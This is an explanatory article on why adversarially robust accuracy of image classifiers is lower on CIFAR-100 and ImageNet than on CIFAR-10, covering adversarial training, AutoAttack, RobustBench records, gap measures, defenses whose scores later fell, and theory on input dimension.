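# Why Adversarially Robust Accuracy Is Lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10

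## The datasets, attacks and training method being compared

Adversarial robustness is how well an image classifier performs on images that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers mostly measure it on three public collections of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best models classify about 75% of test images correctly under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images of the same size, the figure is about 44%. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger photographs. The top ImageNet entry in the model tables of *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, scores about 60%, and a 2024 model that learned from about a billion web images reached 71%. These scores are higher than those on CIFAR-100, but the attacker on ImageNet may change each pixel value only half as much.

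### The three datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both CIFAR datasets by labelling parts of a larger collection of tiny web images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so a model receives 3,072 numbers per image. This count is the input dimension, *d*.

The ten classes in CIFAR-10 are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The classes are well separated. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the automobile class includes sedans and SUVs, the truck class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but ten times as many classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. Its classes form 20 groups of five related classes, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, or baby, boy, girl,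 man and woman.

The two CIFAR datasets make a fairly clean comparison because the image size, the total number of training images and the attacker's budget are the same for both. However, CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class, so one cannot tell from the raw scores which difference lowers robust accuracy.

"ImageNet" here means the 1,000-class subset from an annual competition, often called ImageNet-1K. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check that each one showed the intended object. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions, and the list has included 120 breeds since then. The photographs vary in size. Researchers commonly shrink and crop them to 224×224 pixels, which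 gives 150,528 numbers per image, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR image.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32×32 | 32×32 | usually 224×224 after cropping |
| Input dimension (*d*) | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,280 (from 732 to 1,300) |
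| Standard l-infinity budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

ImageNet has more classes and many more pixels per image than CIFAR-100, but it also has more than twice as many training images per class, so it is not harder in every respect.

### Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

Take an image $x$, written as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, whose correct class is $y$. A classifier $f$ computes one score per class and answers with the highest. If it classifies $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$ for which

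$$\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

An attack succeeds when the model's answer becomes wrong, the change $\delta$ is no larger than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and the result is still a valid image.

The size of a change depends on the norm, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

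The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by at most 8 levels, around 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as 8 or round it to 0.031. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which would let an attacker shift one value by half its range if the rest stayed the same. The l-infinity budget forbids that shift but allows the attacker to move all 3,072 values by 8 levels, a change with an l2 size of about 1.74, well over the l2 budget. Robustness figures therefore mean little without both the norm and the budget. The comparisons here use l-infinity unless the text specifies l2.

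Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is meant to be the share it classifies correctly under *every* change within the budget. The attacker can also leave an image unchanged, so any image the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Exact robust accuracy depends on how a model handles every perturbation within the budget, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing it is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Researchers instead attack each image as strongly as they can and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The published number is thus an upper bound on the true one. A better attack can lower it, and a poor attack can make a weak model look strong. From here on, robust accuracy means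 the share of test images still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried so far within the budget.

Researchers chose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same for any image within the budget. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness, because a real attacker could also rotate an image, recolour it or put a sticker on the object.

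### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small on the training images. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

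The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss small even under that change. The approach is appealing because a small loss at the inner maximum means a small loss for every allowed change, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack will be used.

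Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Their CIFAR-10 settings were a budget of 8 levels and 7 steps of 2 levels each. A single training step then goes like this.

1. Take a training image and shift each pixel value by a random amount of at most 8 levels. This is the starting point $x^0$.
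2. Run the network on the image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values (not the weights). For each value, the gradient gives the direction that would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient and move every value 2 levels in that direction ($\alpha = 2$). Under the l-infinity rule each value has its own allowance, so there is no reason to save it for the values with the largest gradients.
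4. Project the result back into the allowed region, which is the job of $\Pi$. If a value began at 120 and has now reached 129, the projection puts it back to 128.
5. Repeat the last three operations until 7 steps are done.
6. Compute the loss on the altered image, with the original correct label, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

The method then moves to new images. When it returns to an image, it computes a new perturbation from a new random start, because the weights have changed since it last used that image.

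It is not obvious that seven small steps come near the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many different maxima with very similar loss values, so one run of a gradient-based attack is probably about as good as another. This evidence is not a proof, and they say that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. It is also not obvious that updating the weights at the altered image reduces the loss in the min-max formula. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

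A version that needs less computation takes a single large step, called the fast gradient sign method. At the full CIFAR-10 budget this failed, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave the same answer for every image after PGD training. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary has to be more complicated to keep whole boxes of nearby images on the correct side than to separate only the original points.

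The most common variant of this recipe is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which starts from the fact that errors under attack are of two kinds: images that the model gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within reach of its decision boundary. It therefore minimises a sum,

$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')),$$

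where the first term rewards correct answers on clean images, the second penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and for its altered copy, and a larger $1/\lambda$ buys robust accuracy at the price of clean accuracy.

### AutoAttack

PGD is also used to test robustness, but it is unreliable when the person running it has to choose the settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives nearly all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which left the model's decisions unchanged but restored the gradients,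 and the attack started to work.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model and dataset:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if progress has stalled, for instance if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss.
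- **Targeted APGD** uses the same search but aims at one particular wrong class at a time. Its loss divides the gap between the correct class and the target by the spread among the model's top scores, so rescaling the scores cannot hide the gradient.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, instead of the worst change inside a fixed budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

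An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The attacks are varied because individual attacks can fail badly on particular models, and two attacks that break the same number of images often break different ones.

AutoAttack's two targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The limit keeps computation and memory down, since the untargeted form of FAB needs more of both as the number of classes grows. The other two attacks can end in any class, so the remaining classes still get some testing. Any weakness missed because of the limit would make models on the larger datasets look more robust than they are, so the limit cannot be the reason for their lower scores. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence,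 not as the strongest attack possible.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that made AutoAttack a standard evaluation. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models at the budgets in the table above, and keep many of the models available for download. They also accept results from outside attacks designed for a specific model, and if one finds a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure too. A warning appears when Square Attack, which should be weaker, succeeds on noticeably more images than the gradient-based attacks, because that suggests something is blocking the gradients. The leaderboard also marks entries that used extra data, meaning real images from outside the benchmark's training set.

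Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence. The first is models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, for example because they round pixel values coarsely; gradient attacks cannot work on these. The second is models with a random component. Their answer to the same image can change between runs, which makes robust accuracy harder to define and adds noise to the gradients. The third is models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. In the maintainers' experience, these designs usually make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues concede that excluding these designs could discourage research on them, and they plan to relax the rules if reliable tests appear.

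Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which researchers use as the test set, would take too long, so RobustBench scores every model on the same 5,000 randomly chosen images. The standard error is roughly 0.7 percentage points for a robust accuracy near 60%, so a difference of a few tenths between two entries may be sampling error. RobustBench also lets each model shrink and crop the images in its own way, treating input size as a design choice like architecture. The budget stays at 4/255 per pixel value whatever the resolution.

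## How large the gap is and how to measure it

In the best published results, robust accuracy is about 31 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it is 15 points lower than on CIFAR-10 if only models on RobustBench are counted, or 4 points lower if a stronger model from outside RobustBench is included. Other reasonable measures give different gaps, and by one of them robust accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

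### The records on each benchmark

Each row below shows the highest record set that year. The first number is robust accuracy and the number in brackets is the same model's clean accuracy, both in percent. A dash means no new record.

| Year | CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) | CIFAR-100 (budget 8/255) | ImageNet (budget 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 (87.14) | none listed | none listed |
| 2019 | 59.53 (89.69) | 28.42 (59.23) | 29.22 (62.56) |
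| 2020 | 65.87 (91.10) | 36.88 (69.15) | 38.14 (68.46) |
| 2021 | 66.56 (92.23) | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 47.60 (73.76) |
| 2023 | 71.07 (93.27) | 42.66 (75.22) | 59.68 (78.62) |
| 2024 | 73.71 (93.68) | – | 71.0 (83.9) |
| 2025 | 74.97 (95.76) | 44.07 (82.45) | – |

Most of these figures and dates come from RobustBench. The older rows show how models scored against newer attacks, and these scores can be lower than the ones their developers first published.

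Wu, Song and colleagues set the two 2025 records in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. RobustBench does not list their models. Its top models are a CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024, at 73.71%, and a CIFAR-100 model by Wang, Pang and colleagues from 2023, at 42.66%. The 71.0% on ImageNet also comes from outside the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports it for a model trained on web images and tested the way RobustBench tests models.

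The leaderboard's top ImageNet entry scores 59.68%, and an earlier model, a large transformer called Swin-L, scores 59.56%, a difference of only six test images. The choice of test images can change a score by far more than that. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the same Swin-L network on a random sample of 1,000 validation images.

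The CIFAR-100 record has grown by about half since 2019, when Hendrycks and colleagues had a model with 28.42%. Measuring from the lowest CIFAR-100 score on RobustBench, 18.95% from a 2020 paper by Rice and colleagues, would make the record appear to have more than doubled. On ImageNet, the 26.24% that Wong and colleagues reached in 2020 would also be a misleading starting point, because a 2019 model had already scored 29.22%.

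A short search of work up to December 2026 found no higher score on any of the three benchmarks, though one may exist. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024. Some recent papers compare training methods on small networks and may well improve on other methods for networks of that size, but their scores are much lower than the records. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a low-compute training method on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. With the same type of network, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports scores between 26% and 51% on three datasets, one of them CIFAR-100.

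### Different measures of the lag

The next table shows several measures for the current best models. ImageNet has two columns, one for the leaderboard's best model and one for the web-trained model, because their results differ so much.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, RobustBench | ImageNet, web-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.76% | 82.45% | 78.62% | 83.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 74.97% | 44.07% | 59.68% | 71.0% |
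| Points behind CIFAR-10 | – | 30.9 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| Log-odds of robust accuracy | 1.10 | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Survival rate | 78.3% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| Years behind CIFAR-10 | – | about 7 | about 4 | about 1 |

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points. In 2019, robust accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was about 30 points lower than on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 gap is still about 31 points, while the ImageNet gap has halved on RobustBench and mostly closed with the web-trained model. Since 2019, the robust accuracy record has risen by 15.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on CIFAR-100, so the records for those years don't support Bunzel's claim that progress on CIFAR-100 has been "much slower" than on CIFAR-10.

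**Log-odds.** A gap of 31 points can mean different things at different heights on the scale. In 2019 the best CIFAR-100 model classified 48% as many attacked images correctly as the best CIFAR-10 model did. That figure is now 59%, so CIFAR-100 seems to be catching up. But if one counts failures instead, the CIFAR-100 model failed on 1.8 times as many images in 2019 and fails on 2.2 times as many now, so it seems to be falling behind. Both calculations are correct. Log-odds avoid the choice by treating successes and failures alike. If $p$ is robust accuracy written as a fraction,

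$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, the gap between the two CIFAR datasets has barely changed, from 1.31 in 2019 to 1.34 now. The ImageNet gap fell over the same period from 1.27 to 0.70, or to 0.20 with the web-trained model. Log-odds always rise with accuracy, so they cannot change the order of the datasets, but they are useful for comparing gaps from different years.

The **survival rate** is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that withstand an attack. On this measure, the web-trained ImageNet model moves into first place with 84.6%, ahead of the best CIFAR-10 model, and the best ImageNet model on RobustBench is only 2.4 points behind. CIFAR-100 stays last by a wide margin. A large part of ImageNet's deficit in robust accuracy therefore comes from images that the models misclassify without any attack. The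 lead doesn't show that ImageNet models are more robust, because the ImageNet attacker has half the budget.

Recent progress on CIFAR-100 also looks smaller when measured by survival rate. The 2020 record holder had a survival rate of 53.3%, the 2023 one reached 56.7%, and the 2025 one fell back to 53.5%. The 2025 model's gain over the 2023 model therefore comes entirely from higher clean accuracy, which more than offsets the drop in survival rate.

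Survival rate alone is a poor basis for ranking models, because a network that learns only the easy images can score highly on it. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its survival rate is 100% because no attack can change its answer. A less extreme example on RobustBench is a five-layer network from 2020, built so that its developers could prove some of its robustness mathematically. It has 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy. Its survival rate of 73% is slightly higher than that of the 2020 record holder, which had twice its robust accuracy.

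The gap can also be measured in years, by finding when CIFAR-10 models had the score that a harder dataset has reached since. The 2025 CIFAR-100 record of 44.07% almost equals the 44.04% of the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, which RobustBench dates to 2018, so the gap is about seven years. ImageNet's 59.68% from late 2023 is close to the CIFAR-10 record from late 2019, and its 71.0% from 2024 is close to the CIFAR-10 record of 71.07% from 2023. These numbers are easy to grasp but probably the least reliable in the table. They depend on how fast CIFAR-10 scores rose in a given period, so they can change even if nothing changes on the other datasets. For ImageNet, they also compare scores under different perturbation budgets.

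**Loss of clean accuracy.** Bunzel measures how much clean accuracy a robust model loses compared with an ordinarily trained one, which matters to someone deciding whether to use a robust model. Where Bunzel had a clean score for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 again does worst and ImageNet is close to CIFAR-10, but only ten CIFAR-100 models had an exact match. Bunzel also gives a CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points that includes approximate matches, but this looks too high. For the top CIFAR-100 model, the implied comparison score is 95.34%, which is the score Bunzel uses for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

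CIFAR-100 ranks last on all of these measures except clean accuracy. ImageNet's rank depends on the measure and the model chosen.

### Splitting the CIFAR-100 gap in two

The records come from different networks and training methods, which could explain some of the difference between datasets. A 2023 comparison avoids this problem because Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on both CIFAR datasets, each time with 50 million extra images from a generative model. This convolutional network has 70 layers that are 16 times wider than in the basic design. According to RobustBench, it reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

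The gap is 28 points, nearly as large as the gap between the records, so differences between teams cannot explain much of it. We can split it into two parts because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times survival rate. The survival rate is 75.8% for the CIFAR-10 model and 56.7% for the CIFAR-100 model. If the CIFAR-100 model kept its survival rate but had the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy, it would score 52.9%, a gain of 10.2 points. If it kept its clean accuracy but had the CIFAR-10 model's survival rate, it would score 57.0%, a gain of 14.4 points.

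These gains add up to 24.6 points, not 28. The missing 3.4 points appear only when both factors improve together, and there is no obvious way to assign them to one or the other. Logarithms solve this problem because they turn the product into a sum:

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{70.69}{42.66}}_{0.505} \;=\; \underbrace{\ln\frac{93.25}{75.22}}_{0.215\ \text{(clean accuracy)}} \;+\; \underbrace{\ln\frac{75.8}{56.7}}_{0.290\ \text{(survival rate)}}$$

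So about 43% of the gap is lower clean accuracy and about 57% is lower survival.

The split is not a constant of the two datasets. The same calculation for other pairs of models gives quite different answers:

| Model | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Survival rate, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Share of gap from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020), no extra data | 85.29% / 60.86% | 67.0% / 49.3% | 52% |
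| WideResNet-70-16 (2020), extra data | 91.10% / 69.15% | 72.3% / 53.3% | 48% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023), generated data | 93.25% / 75.22% | 75.8% / 56.7% | 43% |
| Vision transformer (2025), generated data | 95.76% / 82.45% | 78.3% / 53.5% | 28% |

Gowal and colleagues trained the two models from 2020, and Wu and colleagues trained the one from 2025. From the first row to the last, the difference in clean accuracy shrinks from 24 points to 13, while the difference in survival rate grows from 18 points to 25. Newer CIFAR-100 models classify many more clean images correctly than older ones, but attacks still change many of their correct answers, and this now accounts for most of the gap.

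The models in the last row are less closely matched than those in the other rows, because Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES using a robustness penalty weight of 5 on CIFAR-100 and 3 on CIFAR-10. A larger weight normally favours survival over clean accuracy, so the difference in weights probably doesn't explain the CIFAR-100 model's lower survival rate.

The split is also only arithmetic, so it does not show how raising clean accuracy would affect robust accuracy. The additional images classified correctly might be hard ones that an attacker can easily cause the model to misclassify. Adversarial training explains only part of the gap in clean accuracy between the two datasets. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller version of the same design, at 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, a difference of 15 points. Wang, Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained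 models of that size differ by 20 points, so roughly three quarters of the gap exists without adversarial training.

### Scores that later fell

Better attacks have mostly lowered the measured robust accuracy of plain adversarially trained networks by tiny amounts. A newer attack lowered the figure for the CIFAR-100 model by Wang, Pang and colleagues from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image out of 10,000. Networks with an added component have sometimes lost much more.

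*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is the case that affects all three benchmarks. The researchers modified the most robust models on the leaderboard without further training. A network computes many intermediate values, or features, for each image, and the features produced by the same filter form a channel. The researchers measured each channel's average and spread over the training images, then inserted a step that replaces values close to the average with the average itself and leaves other values unchanged. They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the image's class, but an attacker can exploit them.

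The published results were new records on all three datasets. But the inserted step is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero, and an attack that follows gradients gets no information from the features it flattens. Amini and colleagues mention the zero gradient as an obstacle to training a network with the step in place, but it is also an obstacle for AutoAttack. An attack can avoid this problem by running the real network forwards while computing gradients as if the flat step were a smoother function. Attacks of this kind reduced the CIFAR scores to below those of the unmodified models, and the ImageNet score is now below that of its base model as well.

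| | Unmodified model | MeanSparse, as published | MeanSparse, best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The final differences are between 0.4 and 0.7 points, and the unmodified models may not have been attacked as hard. This is too little to conclude that MeanSparse makes these networks weaker, but no good evidence remains that it makes them stronger. The old numbers are still used. Bunzel ranks models by their AutoAttack scores and therefore puts MeanSparse first on every benchmark.

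RobustBench records a larger drop for a 2021 CIFAR-10 model that combined an existing robust network with a component based on differential equations. The model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, almost five points above the record at the time. When testers then tried adversarial images made for the original network, its score fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) would have changed the CIFAR-100 results more than any of these. It reported 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, which is above the current record of 44.07%, and a higher figure with adversarial training. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and combines the predictions from several layers of the network to try to stop any single layer from dominating.

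Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and first got results similar to its developers', 47.9% on CIFAR-100 and 61.8% on CIFAR-10. They then tested whether the original attack was strong enough to trust by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, because the random noise and the unusual method of combining predictions hid useful gradients.

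Attacks that accounted for both features reduced robust accuracy to about 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used only 100 test images per dataset, so these figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to make the original claim true. Fort found an error in the first version of their attack, which had allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. The figures here are from the corrected version.

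One argument for the defence was that attacks on it produce changes a person can interpret, such as a cat that starts to look like a dog. Many robust models have this property, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that a model can have it and still be easy to fool. Their results apply to the version without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the adversarially trained models or their code, so the higher CIFAR-100 figure remains untested.

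## Image resolution and the size of the allowed perturbation

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and perturbation budget, so neither factor can explain the gap between them. ImageNet's images are larger, which some researchers think makes them easier to attack, but its perturbation budget is smaller, which makes attacks harder.

### What the budgets allow

Under an l-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, the longest change moves all $d$ values the full distance. Its l2 length is

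$$\sqrt{\underbrace{\varepsilon^2+\dots+\varepsilon^2}_{d\ \text{terms}}}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

The maximum l2 distance an attacker can move an image is 1.74 for CIFAR, as given earlier, and 4/255 × 388 = 6.09 for ImageNet. The ImageNet attacker can therefore move an image 3.5 times as far, despite having half the budget per value.

An l2 budget covers the whole image, so dividing it by $\sqrt d$ gives the change per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

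| | CIFAR | ImageNet at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (*d*) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √*d* | 55.4 | 388.0 |
| l-infinity budget, in levels per value | 8 | 4 |
| Longest l2 change within that budget | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Usual l2 budget | 0.5 | 2 or 3 |
| l2 budget spread evenly, in levels per value | 2.3 | 1.3 or 2.0 |

ImageNet's l2 budget looks four to six times as large as CIFAR's, but it is smaller per pixel value.

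Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, point out that a fixed l-infinity budget gives the attacker at least as much power at higher resolution, because each value can still change by the same amount and there are more values. A fixed l2 budget becomes weaker, because the same total has to cover more values. One can raise the l2 budget in proportion to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, but the attacker can then concentrate the larger total on a few pixels, so this rule may favour the attacker.

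The standard budgets seem to be conventions, and nothing about them suggests that anyone chose them to make the datasets equally hard. The 8/255 for CIFAR-10 goes back at least to the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Singh and colleagues call 4/255 the standard for ImageNet, but add that larger changes might still be imperceptible. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, propose a rule for converting budgets between norms and image sizes:

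$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

Here $p$ is the norm and $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the same for every image size. This keeps the typical change per pixel and the average ratio of image to perturbation constant. Applied to the CIFAR budgets, the rule gives ImageNet an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 3.5, both larger than the ImageNet budgets in use.

### The argument that larger images are easier to attack

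The oldest version of the argument comes from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, and it needs only a linear classifier. Suppose the score for a class is $w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score changes it by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, d\,\overline{|w|},$$

where $\overline{|w|}$ is the average size of a weight. Each change is tiny, but they all push the same way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its typical effect grows only with $\sqrt d$. If all weights have about the same size, the attack therefore does about 55 times as much as noise on a CIFAR image and 388 times as much on an ImageNet image.

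The formula seems to imply that vulnerability grows in proportion to $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this, because weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Programmers normally start training with random weights whose variance is one divided by the number of inputs, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$, and the change in the score is about

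$$\varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

This is the same quantity as the l2 length above. By this reasoning, an attack at the standard budget should shift the output 3.5 times as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR.

For small $\varepsilon$, an attack can raise a deep network's loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, before training, this sum grows with $\sqrt d$ in most standard architectures, where $d$ is the input dimension. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but in their experiments the growth persisted after both ordinary and PGD training. It weakened as they penalised large gradients more strongly during training, and eventually disappeared.

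The linear explanation has other weaknesses. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, note that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. They tested the explanation on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, by penalising large weights to different degrees and attacking the resulting networks with a single-step attack. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so they could not conclude that linearity caused the loss of accuracy, although linearity did seem to be related to how confident the networks were in their wrong answers.

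*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tries to show that *no* classifier can be robust on large images. It treats an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and its argument has three steps.

1. The images of a class are spread through the cube, and their probability density is nowhere higher than some number $U$.
2. The classifier gives that class no more than half of the cube, which must hold for all but at most one class. The other classes together fill at least half.
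3. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Most images of the class are therefore a short distance from a region with a different label.

For l2 changes of length $\varepsilon$, the share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong already or can be made to get wrong is at least

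$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent is taken from *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrected an error in the original statement. Suppose ten classes divide the cube evenly and each is uniform over its part, so $U=10$. A change of length 1 is then enough for at least 93% of images to be misclassified. This is very short compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR cube, which has length 55. If the change per pixel stays the same while the images grow, $\varepsilon$ grows with $\sqrt d$ and the share of misclassified images approaches 100%.

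This theorem doesn't settle the question for the benchmarks, because its guarantee is too weak under the l-infinity norm. For l-infinity changes, the formula is the same, with the l-infinity budget in place of $\varepsilon$. At 8/255 it gives a value below zero even for $U=1$, the most spread-out class possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues say that this isn't just due to a loose proof, because some sets come close to the bound. A tighter version can give a meaningful guarantee for a class that fills a very small share of the cube, as at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must.

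Step 1 is an even bigger problem. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so real images occupy a minute part of the cube and $U$ is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of this part by drawing a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and writing its volume as $e^{-\lambda d}$. The theorem might still apply if $\lambda$ stayed near zero as images grew, but for photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96.

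Even with the smaller value, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only once the mean squared change reaches about $0.80/\pi$, or 0.25. A change that large shifts a typical pixel value by half its range, which would ruin the picture. The successful attacks in the same study mostly needed changes of between 0.3 and 2.5 levels out of 255. The volume estimates are rough, because the researchers had too few photographs and made at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, rotating and cropping them. But the theorem's threshold is so far above the changes the attacks needed that better estimates would probably not make the guarantee cover them.

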